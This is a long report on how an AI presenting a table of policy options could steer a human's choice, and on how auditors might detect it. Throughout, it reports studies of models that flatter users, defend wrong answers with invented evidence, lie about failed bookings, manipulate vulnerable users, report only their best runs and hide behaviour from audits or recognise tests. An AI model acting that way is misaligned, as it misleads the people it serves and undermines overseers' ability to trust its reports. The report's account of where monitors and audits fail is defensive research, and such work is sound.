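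Stating an exchange rate in advance could protect the chatbot company's chooser from arguments as well as decoys. If she writes down her rate of 10, C is her best option in the table. The AI can't then win her over to D just by describing its low number of harmful answers, because her loss already counts them. It has to give her a reason to lower her rate below 5 or show that one of the numbers is wrong, and she can judge either claim separately. The participants in these experiments recorded choices or ratings, not exchange rates, so nobody yet knows whether people would hold on to a rate more firmly than to an option.

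## Why would an AI steer, by design or by accident of training?

In the experiments on how far people follow an AI, researchers gave the AI the preference it argued for. A deployed AI could acquire a preference in four ways. The company that runs the AI may have written the preference into its instructions. Its training may have rewarded whatever people approve of. It may have picked up habits that favour some options over others. Or it may have a goal of its own that depends on which option the person chooses.

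### An operator's instructions

The operator, the business that sets up the AI, may want something different from the person who makes the choice. For example, a vendor of strict filters could tell its AI to favour D. The experiment with sponsored books showed how well such instructions can work.

Instructions can lead an AI to steer even if they don't name a preferred result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with different assigned personas analysed the same data to answer the same question, in four fields from political science to biology. The personas alone produced different and often opposite conclusions, which matched the personas' beliefs. Forty-two human research teams had already analysed one of the datasets, on immigration, and the agents reproduced 72 percent of the ideological gap in the teams' estimates. When each report was read alone, 86 percent of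 the agents' reports passed an independent AI review of their methods, and 78 percent passed review by a majority of human experts.

So an operator might get the AI to recommend D just by writing "you are a cautious child-safety analyst". An auditor who read the instructions would object to "favour D" but might see nothing wrong with the role description, and the operator may not have intended to steer the recommendation.

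### What approval training rewards

Developers usually train a chatbot partly on people's judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict those judgements, and training then makes highly rated answers more likely.

People rate a table of options long before they find out how well the policy they picked works. A chooser may prefer a short table that recommends the policy she already leaned towards, because a full table takes more effort to read and may include an awkward option that makes her favourite look bad. If she and others like her rate the short tables higher, an AI trained on those ratings learns to recommend what the chooser already favours and to leave awkward options out. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the AI favouring any policy.

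Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this training increases sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The direction of the change depends on whether sycophantic answers from the original model earn a higher average reward than its other answers. The same reasoning applies to flattering tables. A common form of RLHF balances reward against staying close to the original model, and if flattering tables earn g more reward than the others, it changes their odds as follows:

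new odds = old odds × e^(g/β),

where a smaller β means stronger training. Suppose 10 percent of the AI's tables are flattering at first, and people approve of 75 percent of those and 60 percent of the rest. Then g is 0.15. If β is 0.05, the share of flattering tables rises from 10 to about 69 percent.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. In this example the penalty would be 0.15. But developers can only penalise behaviour they recognise. They can fairly easily check whether an answer agrees with a belief the user stated, but noticing a missing option is harder because they have to know what else the AI could have shown.

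In two experiments from 2024, approval training produced misleading behaviour. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. After training, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the models were barely more accurate. In one version of the question task, evaluators accepted 65 percent of wrong answers, up from 41 percent. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run.

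*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot trained on ratings from simulated users. In one task it had to book a trip, but the booking tool failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when it told them so. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip by asking, for instance, whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The second tactic is close to steering with a table, since the chatbot made an option look worse because pursuing it would have lowered its rating.

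In another task, only some of the simulated users rewarded manipulation. Even when they made up 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from context and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. The researchers built these weaknesses into the users, so the experiment shows that training can teach a chatbot to exploit them, but not how common they are in real people.

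More recent work suggests that approval training isn't the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. It put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far the claim moved the model towards B. Models trained only to predict text already shifted towards the suggested answer, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source.

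Giving in to an objection was different. When a user questioned an answer without suggesting another, the text-prediction models mostly kept their answers, but every model with further training dropped its answer more often than the text-prediction model it was built from. Some of these models had so far been further trained only to imitate example answers, so training directly on approval can't be the whole explanation. When the user did suggest another answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

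If these results carry over from quiz questions, a chooser who says she favours D before asking for a table may get one that favours D, even from an AI that nobody trained on approval. If she objects to a recommendation of C, further training makes the AI more likely to drop it. Either way, the AI pushes people towards what they already believed. Because those beliefs differ from person to person, an experiment that only compares how often each policy is chosen could miss this effect.

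There are signs of this outside the laboratory. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps people run A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different users. The experimenters wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent suggested ways to get them, such as removing data from unfavourable days. This looks like sycophancy, though nobody traced it to a particular stage of training.

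### Habits that favour some options

An AI may also favour some options out of habit, by proposing the same thing repeatedly. Yao and colleagues found that further training makes models firmer, meaning that they put more probability on their preferred answer. Suppose the company asks an AI for a filter setting ten times. If the AI has a 60 percent chance of proposing its preferred setting each time, it will almost never propose it all ten times. If the chance is 95 percent, it will do so in about 60 percent of cases. Yao and colleagues measured answers to multiple-choice questions, so it is only a guess that the options an AI invents would narrow in the same way.

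Another habit is to pick whatever is listed first. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. The researchers invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes, that the systems could not have seen in training. They offered 20 datasets in random order and asked for four. When Agent Laboratory made a selection, it picked the first four on the list 82 percent of the time.

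The order of the metrics mattered too. The researchers offered two equally good measures of accuracy, one weighted towards sequences with many different shapes and the other towards those with many colours. When the shape measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which planted errors made results look worse on it than on the colour measure. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 used neither measure in 16 of 40 runs, instead reporting others such as training loss or the F1 score, which are both standard in the field. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system picked metrics to look good. But an AI that replaces the company's metrics with familiar ones can change which policies are on the frontier, whatever its reason.

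Language models also respond to context when they make choices. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested 12 models on about 140,000 questions, each offering a standard and a premium version of a product such as a chef's knife. Some questions presented the purchase as a treat and others as practical. Every model chose the premium version more often when the purchase was a treat, and the average model did so more than twice as often. Describing the product as a reward instead of an ordinary purchase raised the premium share by 248 percent, while paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised it by 36 percent. The effects were largest where a model had no strong initial preference, which is also when decoys seem to work best on people.

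Sensitivity to context did not reliably fall as models became more capable. The largest Gemma model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest, but in the Qwen family the two largest models were less sensitive than the two smallest. Letting Qwen models reason step by step before answering didn't reduce their sensitivity, and in two of them sensitivity increased.

The models resembled people in what they chose but less so in how they weighed price and quality. Sun and colleagues tested the theory that thinking of a purchase as a treat makes a person care less about price and more about quality. Only 26 percent of the combinations of model and context showed both changes, and 12 percent showed the opposite of both. No human group answered the same questions, so the comparison relies on the theory and on earlier studies of people. Each question also had only two options, so the study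 didn't test whether decoys change models' choices or whether models prefer the middle option.

What an AI read earlier may affect its policy recommendation most. When eight example purchases in the prompt were all treats instead of all practical, the share of premium choices on a neutral question rose from 49 to 74 percent. By analogy, an AI that has just read eight memos about child safety might mark D as the default, while one that has read eight complaints about refusals might mark B, given the same test results. The chooser would see only the marked default, not what the AI had read.

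### Research agents that report their best run

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the two systems pick the results that look best. Machine-learning researchers normally develop a method on training and validation data and use separate test data only once, at the end. If they choose among versions by test score, the winner's score will be too high on average, which is another example of the optimiser's curse.

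The researchers took five versions of each project that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so the version with the best scores on the training and validation data had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept making the same choices.

| System and version | Chosen with original scores (percent) | Chosen with test scores reversed (percent) |
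|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best on training and validation | 78.5 | 43.5 |
| Agent Laboratory, worst on training and validation | 1 | 10 |
| The AI Scientist v2, best on training and validation | 82 | 31.5 |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst on training and validation | 0 | 49 |

Both systems were influenced by the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 picked the otherwise worst version about half the time. The immediate cause is that the software component that decides which version to pursue or report can see the test results. An AI could produce these results without wanting to deceive anyone.

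The systems also sometimes tested their methods on part of the data, or on data they had made up, without saying so in the paper. In some runs of The AI Scientist v2, planted errors should have limited accuracy to 70 or 80 percent, but the system reported 100 percent.

According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Shah told a conference in Vancouver that the agents had fabricated results when experiments went badly, and had run an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. The preprint supports the second claim more directly than the first, because the made-up data it describes usually came from shortcuts that the agents did not disclose in their papers. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, said the findings were worth taking seriously and that such systems already come with warnings that they need human oversight.

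A later case is harder to blame on the software around the model. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) recounts an evaluation by Owen in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they knew they were doing it. Most of the improvement they claimed disappeared without the selection.

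Other agents have behaved better. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that a review of the code and model outputs from two research projects found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents gave up their initial marketable claims in favour of negative results. Some collaborators thought the agents had settled on a negative result too soon.

Whether an AI steers seems to depend heavily on the setting. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), leading agents refused to select favourable results in one setting but selected them in up to 100 percent of their analyses in another. The wording of a request can matter too. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* cites a study in which agents refused to manipulate an analysis but agreed once the user asked for valid reasons to do it. The chatbot company therefore can't assume that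 an AI that reported all its runs in the last project will do so in the next.

### When the AI gains from the choice

None of this requires the AI to care which policy the human picks. But it might care if the choice affected it. For example, a company might have an AI map the tradeoff between the cost of monitoring AI systems and the risk of missing misbehaviour. An AI that wanted less monitoring would have a reason to make the cheap options look good.

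Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how to find such reasons with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An AI can gain by influencing something only if a path of arrows leads from the AI's decision, through that thing, to what the AI is trying to maximise. Suppose the chatbot company scores its AI on how few harmful requests the chatbot answers after launch and on how accurate the table was:

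- Table → human's selection → harmful requests answered → AI's score
- Table → accuracy of its numbers → AI's score

On the first path, the AI's score depends on which option the human selects, so the AI can gain by influencing her choice. Suppose that, given a plain table, she has an 80 percent chance of picking C and otherwise picks D. The chatbot would then answer 36 harmful requests per 10,000 on average. If a star beside D raised her chance of picking it from 20 to 60 percent, the average would fall to 28, and the AI's score would improve even though neither filter had changed.

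Approval training creates a similar path, in which the table affects her opinion of it and her opinion affects the AI's reward. This can give an AI a reason to influence her even if it has no preference between C and D.

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing such a path by changing the objective. In their example, a system that recommends posts is rewarded for clicks, and it can get more clicks by making users' opinions more extreme and their clicks more predictable. If the system is instead rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separate model of users' original preferences, changing their opinions no longer increases its reward.

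Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this idea. They score an action as if the part of the world that the AI should not manipulate had developed as it would have after some default action. For the chatbot company, this gives

score = U(a, Z(ā)),

where U is the original way of scoring, a is the table the AI shows, ā is a plain table, and Z(ā) is what the human would pick from the plain table. The AI's score then counts 36 harmful answers with or without the star, so the star gains it nothing. It still gains from accurate numbers, because that path doesn't run through her selection.

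Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A short path is worth 10 points and a long path is worth 1, but a person is standing in the way on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with the modified objective scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, it takes the short path. Similarly, the company's AI could adapt to whichever policy the human picked without having a reason to influence her choice.

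The method requires somebody to estimate what she would have picked from the plain table, and if the AI can influence that estimate, it can again gain by steering. An AI with no incentive to influence her selection also has no incentive to make the table easy to understand, unless the company rewards clarity separately. The AI may still steer by accident. In a simulated recommendation system, the modified objective made users' preferences change more slowly, but even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

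The diagram also assumes that the AI pursues the objective the company gave it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. A missing path therefore rules out intentional steering only if the diagram shows the AI's real goal. If training left the AI with a different goal, such as avoiding monitoring, changing its official score may not remove its reason to steer.

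### Is there evidence of AIs steering for their own ends?

A sceptic can fairly say that the evidence for the other causes is much better. Experiments have shown that instructions, approval training and habits can all change what an AI reports or recommends. None of the studies described here shows an AI arranging options to serve a goal that nobody had given it or rewarded. Williams and colleagues found some signs of strategic manipulation in their trained models' hidden scratchpad reasoning, but the models were mostly justifying whatever training had rewarded. Agent Laboratory is hard to describe as self-serving, because it reported a metric that made it look worse.

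But these studies were not designed to find self-directed steering. They did not have an AI map a tradeoff in which it had a stake, such as how closely people would monitor it. Wen, Williams and Yao also used small models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about larger models' goals or ability to plan. The table alone wouldn't reveal the cause, because an AI that puts D first to serve its own goal produces the same table as one that does so out of habit. The sceptic is right about what researchers have shown so far, but those findings don't establish how likely more capable systems are to steer for their own ends.

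### Why the cause matters for the remedy

An AI that always favours the first policy on its list will do so during a test too, so the company can shuffle the list, see how the table changes, and correct for the bias. An AI that steers deliberately has a reason to behave well whenever it recognises a test, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Audits for hidden objectives try to address this problem.

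A method that catches deliberate deception may miss the accidental kind. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a tool for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probe scored 99.3, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance, on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs in response to a trigger. It did no better than chance on models that had learned from ordinary approval training to mislead people.

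Tests can miss even accidental steering. The chatbot that learned to manipulate 2 percent of users could pass a test without recognising it, because it behaved well with almost everyone. If the company tried it on 100 random users, there would be a 13 percent chance that none of them was vulnerable. If two were, as expected, manipulation could change the overall share of users choosing each option by only about 2 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise. Such models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before the training. Williams and colleagues used another model to filter manipulative conversations out of the training data, which helped somewhat but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

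So the company needs to know what the steering depends on, as well as whether anyone intended it. It should test the AI with the kinds of people who will use it, including some who are unsure of their views and inclined to trust the AI, and with requests in the words those people would use. If the AI might be steering on purpose, the company also has to keep it from telling the test apart from real work.

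## What can an audit of the presentation detect?

A company that wants to know whether its AI steers people can examine the options the AI showed, the rule it uses to select them, the choices people make from its tables, or the AI model itself. Researchers have published methods for measuring how well a few options represent a frontier, running randomised experiments on people, and finding hidden objectives in models. Nobody appears to have published a test of how an AI selects options from a frontier for a human, so this section proposes tests for the chatbot example that borrow from audits of other systems.

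### Checking the options shown

The easiest check is to run a dominance filter over the AI's table. This would catch the decoy D*, unless the AI has added a column that keeps D* from being dominated. The auditor can then retest some policies to check the recorded numbers. If the AI logged 50 policies and recorded false numbers for five of them, retesting 10 at random gives a 69 percent chance of including at least one of the five, and retesting 20 gives a 93 percent chance. The sample should come from the whole log, because a false number can also keep a policy out of the table. If the AI recorded that C refuses 8 percent instead of 4, D would appear to dominate C, and even a correctly run filter would remove C.

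Neither check catches an AI that measures all five policies correctly but shows only A, D and E. To catch this, the auditor has to measure what is missing. Sayın (2000) proposed judging a small set of options by its coverage, uniformity and cardinality. Coverage is good if every frontier option has a close neighbour in the set, uniformity is good if no two options in the set are nearly the same, and cardinality is the number of options in the set. A later article, *A Procedure to Find Discrete Representations of the Efficient Set*, explains that unless the set is good enough, the chooser's favourite option in it may not be good enough either.

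Coverage error is the distance from the worst-served frontier option to its nearest neighbour in the table. If y stands for an option on the frontier and r for an option shown,

coverage error = max over y of [ min over r of dist(y, r) ].

*A Polynomial-Time Inner Approximation Algorithm for Multi-Objective and Parametric Optimization* (2025) defines the distance between two options as their largest difference on any metric, as a share of that metric's range. When the AI shows A, D and E, the nearest shown option to both B and C is D. D refuses 6 percentage points more than B, on a range from 1 to 16, and answers 60 fewer harmful requests. Each difference is 40 percent of its metric's range, so the distance from B to D is 0.40. The distance from C to D is 0.27. The coverage error is the larger of these distances, 0.40, and both omitted policies lie in the gap between A and D.

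The table below compares this set with two others on four measures. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (Boehmer and Wittmann, 2025) introduced directed coverage, which counts only the metrics on which the omitted option is better, since those are where the chooser loses something. Hypervolume is the area containing every result that at least one shown option matches or beats, bounded by a fixed bad reference point. The last column is a constructed measure of the most that seeing three policies instead of five could increase a chooser's loss, whatever her exchange rate.

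| Options shown | Coverage error | Directed coverage | Hypervolume (percent of the full frontier's) | Largest extra loss (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, E | 0.27 | 0.13 | 83 | 25 |
| A, D, E | 0.40 | 0.40 | 67 | 50 |
| B, C, D | 0.53 | 0.07 | 99 | almost 100 |

Lower values are better, except for hypervolume. The set A, D, E does worse than A, C, E on every measure. The worst-served chooser has an exchange rate of 20. B and C would each give her a loss of 120, but the lowest loss she can get from the options in the table is 180.

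The measures disagree about the set B, C, D. Its hypervolume is almost perfect, but it has the highest coverage error because it leaves out both ends of the frontier. *Hypervolume-based column-and-constraint generation for bi-objective two-stage robust mixed-integer programs* (2026) states that hypervolume is the only common single-number measure known always to rise when one set improves on another in the sense of dominance, a property auditors want. But *Enhancing Variational Quantum Algorithms for Multicriteria Optimization* (2025) warns that a set with a high hypervolume may still fail to cover the frontier. Boehmer and Wittmann found in experiments that the choice of measure decisively affects which options a pruning method keeps. They also showed that improving an option can cause the best set to drop it under ordinary coverage, but never under directed coverage.

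So the company has to pick a measure based on whether it wants to protect people with extreme exchange rates. It also has to choose a scale. On logarithmic axes, A, D, E has the same coverage error as A, C, E, because every omitted policy is one doubling away from a policy in the table. The measure in the last column avoids this problem, since converting a metric from "per 10,000" to "per million" doesn't change it, but it assumes that the chooser has a constant exchange rate.

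The company should also set a limit, such as a coverage error of 0.3, before the AI produces the table. Ranking the table against the alternatives would be too lenient. Of the ten possible three-row tables, only A, C, E has a lower coverage error than A, D, E, so an auditor who objected only to unusually bad tables would accept A, D, E. Ranking also becomes impractical with more metrics. Boehmer and Wittmann prove that finding the best-covering set is NP-hard with three metrics, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Measuring a given table against a given frontier is still easy.

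### Testing how the AI selects options

One bad table could be an accident, so an auditor needs many tables from the same AI to find a pattern. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) makes a similar point about shopping. Anyone can inspect a shop's shelf, but a language model puts its list of products together as it makes the recommendation, so the only way to learn which brands it shows is to look at its responses.

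The auditor could give the AI problems whose full frontier the auditor already knows, ask for a three-row table each time and record which parts of the frontier are missing. Optimisation researchers already use known frontiers to score search methods. *Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization through Population-based Parallel Surrogate Search* (2019) compares the hypervolume of a method's results with that of the true frontier, after subtracting what the method's starting options already achieved. This report proposes using known frontiers to also test which options an AI shows. The auditor can then use the AI's log to separate the options it found but left out from those it never found.

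A consistent gap doesn't prove that the AI favours anything. An AI that always shows both ends of the frontier and one option in between will leave a gap somewhere. The gap might fall near B and C because the AI favours strict filters, because it tends to pick certain numbers, or because of the order of the rows.

Swapping the metric labels also helps to separate these explanations. Suppose a test problem has five policies, numbered 1 to 5, each scored on refusals and harmful answers per 10,000. Their scores, in order, are (10, 160), (20, 80), (40, 40), (80, 20) and (160, 10). In one version, the first number counts refusals and the second counts harmful answers. In the other, the auditor swaps the labels and changes nothing else.

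| What the AI's selection follows | Shown with original labels | Shown with labels exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The label, keeping more policies with few harmful answers | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 5 |
| The numbers or the row order | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 4, 5 |

If the omission moves with the label, the AI is responding to what the metric means. The auditor should repeat the test on different problems. An AI without a lean would be equally likely to shift either way, so ten out of ten shifts in the same direction would happen by chance only about one time in 500.

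The AI shouldn't follow the label, even though harmful answers may well matter more than refusals, because the company asked it to map the options and left that judgement to the chooser. Following the label is easier to defend if the AI's instructions mention, say, a recent scandal over harmful answers, because the AI may then be trying to help. The auditor should therefore use instructions that give no hint about priorities.

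Published audits show that an AI's selections can depend entirely on a label. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three language models chose from ten skincare products that differed only in brand name. One brand was real and nine were fictional. The models, tested in two languages, recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

Selections can also depend on the order of the options. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, come closest to testing an AI on a frontier. They had language models play patients, physicians and operations staff and choose between pairs of undominated plans for an emergency department. Each plan specified an average waiting time and the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit. The choices depended largely on which plan came first. Taking waiting times and opening hours into account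 predicted new choices better than order alone in only two of the six combinations of model and role.

An auditor who always lists policies from strict to lenient could therefore mistake an effect of row order for a preference for strict filters. The audit has to vary the order and the labels separately, and repeat some problems unchanged to see how much the AI's answers vary between identical runs.

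Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, did all of this in an audit of demographic bias. They collected 1,638,000 decisions from twelve models, mostly systems that return a choice with probabilities instead of text. Swapping two options changed between 0 and 72.6 percent of the choices, depending on the model. One commercial system declined to pick anyone in 99.5 percent of the ambiguous cases, which made it look unbiased, but its probabilities for the remaining answers still favoured the stereotype. The chatbot company's AI might also decline to recommend a policy while scoring D highest internally, so the auditor should record the AI's scores wherever they are available.

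### Measuring the effect on people

Even an AI with a clear lean may not change anyone's choice. To find out whether it does, an auditor can use software outside the AI to randomly vary the finished table's row order, default, units or range of policies for each person, and compare how often people pick each policy. When the range changes, the comparison covers only the policies that appear in both versions.

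This is an ordinary randomised experiment, and researchers have already run such experiments on AI-written text. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports two studies with 529 participants in total. An AI explained its recommendations, and the researchers varied only how the explanation expressed one fact about sustainability. When it stated the fact plainly, people chose the sustainable option at about the rate expected by chance. Describing the fact's good consequences, or saying what other people do, roughly doubled the odds of a sustainable choice. People were equally satisfied and found the explanations equally clear whichever version they read.

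The number of decisions needed depends on the size of the shift. Suppose a share p₁ of people pick D in one version and p₂ in the other. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the auditor needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

decisions per version. The table applies this standard formula to effects of roughly the sizes that earlier experiments found.

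| Share picking D in the two versions (percent) | Comparable effect | Decisions per version |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 86 | An AI agent arguing for D | 23 |
| 36.5 and 63.5 | Opposite defaults | 50 |
| 50 and 67.5 | Moving D to the middle | 121 |
| 50 and 60 | Adding a decoy | 385 |
| 50 and 52 | Manipulating 2 percent of users | 9,804 |

A small audit can be falsely reassuring. With 23 decisions per version, the auditor would detect a shift from 50 to 60 percent only about one time in ten.

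Testing several features together requires fewer people than testing each one separately. If the software randomises order, default, units and range independently, every person counts in all four comparisons, and 770 people are enough to look for a 10-point shift in each. This works as long as the effects don't depend much on one another. But four tests at the 5 percent level have about a 19 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each feature at the 1.25 percent level corrects for this, but raises the number of decisions needed per version from 385 to 547.

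Randomised audits suit a tool that many people use for similar choices, but they don't work for a single consequential decision. The chatbot company's chooser picks one policy from one table, and no statistical test can show what she would have picked from a different one. The company could recruit 770 stand-ins, but it couldn't infer her reaction from their average, and they would have less at stake.

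Simulated choosers cost less, and the auditor can give each one a known exchange rate. But they may choose too carefully. Ceyhan instructed the simulated user of ParetoChat to explore the entire space of results before focusing on promising regions, which a busy executive may not do. Language models also have their own biases, such as the sensitivity to order that Boresta and colleagues found, so people may react differently to the same table.

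### Searching the model for a hidden objective

The remaining approach is to investigate the AI itself. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored answers, then challenged four teams to find that objective. The three teams that found it had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send the model prompts.

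In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the exercise many times. They trained 56 versions of a model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. Some behaviours resemble what a steering AI might do, such as summarising information in a self-promoting way or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. After investigating each version, the investigator made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

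With ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 percent. It used another model to write many opening passages, which the suspect model then continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Two similar tools, which had the suspect model write the user's messages or continue an answer begun for it, reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent. None of these tools needs the model's weights, but they need more control than a normal chat window gives, so a company that rents its AI from a vendor may be able to use only ordinary chat.

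Tools that examine a model's internal activity gave limited help. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average, and on models with stronger training against confessing they lowered it slightly. One tool helped much more with a model that was sceptical of specific AI regulations, raising successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. Averaged over all tools, success ranged from 51.3 percent on the easiest type of model to 22.2 percent on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that deliberately trained behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own.

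A narrow preference is harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour a particular politician in rare circumstances and to behave normally otherwise. In those circumstances, the models favoured the politician in about 70 percent of conversations. Five prompting techniques found nothing when the auditor didn't know which politician to ask about, even if the auditor knew the circumstances. When the auditor knew the name, no technique succeeded more than 17 percent of the time. Checking the training data worked better. Another AI could pick out the planted examples even when they made up a small share of the data, though it made more mistakes as the share fell. A company that uses somebody else's model usually can't see that data.

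Lamerton and Roger also ran a version of the label swap, repeating one audit with four other politicians in place of the favoured one. The models showed the loyal behaviour in 18 percent of responses for the favoured politician and 4 to 8 percent for the others. An auditor of the chatbot company's AI has fewer possible biases to check, and can test directly whether the AI favours strict filters, lenient filters or a particular policy.

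Auditors also raise false alarms. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an AI auditor that had to describe a model's hidden behaviour or conclude that there was none. When the auditor examined an ordinary model with no planted behaviour, it correctly reported none in only about half of its attempts, under two kinds of questioning. In most of its errors, it reported a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit almost any model. A finding such as "this AI wants to promote safety" is therefore weak evidence. The company should ask the auditor for a specific prediction, such as that the AI drops lenient policies when the label mentions harm, and then test that prediction on problems with known frontiers.

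Many AI systems also write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can read it. Reading it may become less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than the previous model to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and calls for auditing techniques that go beyond reading that reasoning.

### Options nobody found and tests the AI recognises

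A coverage check compares the table with the auditor's frontier, which may not be the true one. For real watershed problems with no known frontier, the 2019 study of search methods used the best options that any method found in any trial as the reference frontier. If every search misses the same region, a table can match such a pooled frontier perfectly and still lack the best policy. Good results on problems with known frontiers make a missed region less likely, but only if those problems resemble the real one.

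Metrics that the AI never proposed are harder to detect, because a table can cover the frontier perfectly on the metrics it includes, and every randomised version uses those same metrics. The auditor could ask nurses, customers and the company's lawyers to list what matters to them before they see the AI's metrics, then compare their lists with the AI's. This too is a construction, and it depends on somebody thinking of the missing metric.

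An AI may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models can tell records of tests from records of real use at rates well above chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), another leading model so often mentioned being tested that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on its alignment.

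An AI can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls test recognition the blind spot of any instrument that relies on behaviour, but also cites a study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Training can make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses a case in which training against deception reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

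Known-frontier tests and searches for hidden objectives are the most exposed to this problem, because the AI takes part in them. Checks on finished work are safer, because an auditor can measure the coverage of a real table after the AI has delivered it, and software can shuffle the rows without the AI's knowledge. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some recognition may be unavoidable when a test involves high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do in practice. But producing a table of options is ordinary work, so the company can use old projects to build known-frontier problems that look just like new projects.

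The company can also audit real jobs at random. If it checks one job in five and the AI can't tell which, it has an 89 percent chance of checking at least one of any ten steered tables. The company should always check the table used to choose a safety policy, because that choice is too important to leave to chance.

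## Would a second, independent system expose the steering?

A coverage check compares the AI's table with a fuller frontier, which a second AI system could help supply. Suppose the chatbot company gives the same problem to two systems. The first shows policies A, B and C, and the second shows C, D and E. The company combines the lists, removes any dominated options, and has all five policies again.

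### What merging repairs

One honest and thorough system is enough to undo the other's omissions. If the second system reports the whole frontier, every real option the first one adds is either already on it or dominated by something on it. The merged table is then the same no matter what the first system left out, and the company doesn't need to know which system was honest.

Merging also corrects false numbers that make an option look worse. If the first system records that C refuses 8 percent and the second correctly records 4 percent, the merged list has two entries for C, and the true entry dominates the false one.

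A false number that makes an option look better has the opposite effect. Suppose the first system invents a policy that refuses 4 percent of legitimate requests and answers 10 harmful ones. This policy dominates C, D and E, so the filter deletes all three, even if the second system reported them honestly. The chooser with a rate of 10 sees A, B and the invented policy, and picks the invented one because its loss is only 50.

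The company therefore has to measure the options before it filters them. In a test on 5,000 harmful requests, the invented policy should fail about 20 times if it really performs like C, but only about 5 times if the claim is true. A policy that performs like C would fail 5 times or fewer by chance in less than one test in 10,000. If nobody can run the test, the company can keep every row that it would delete only because of an unverified claim.

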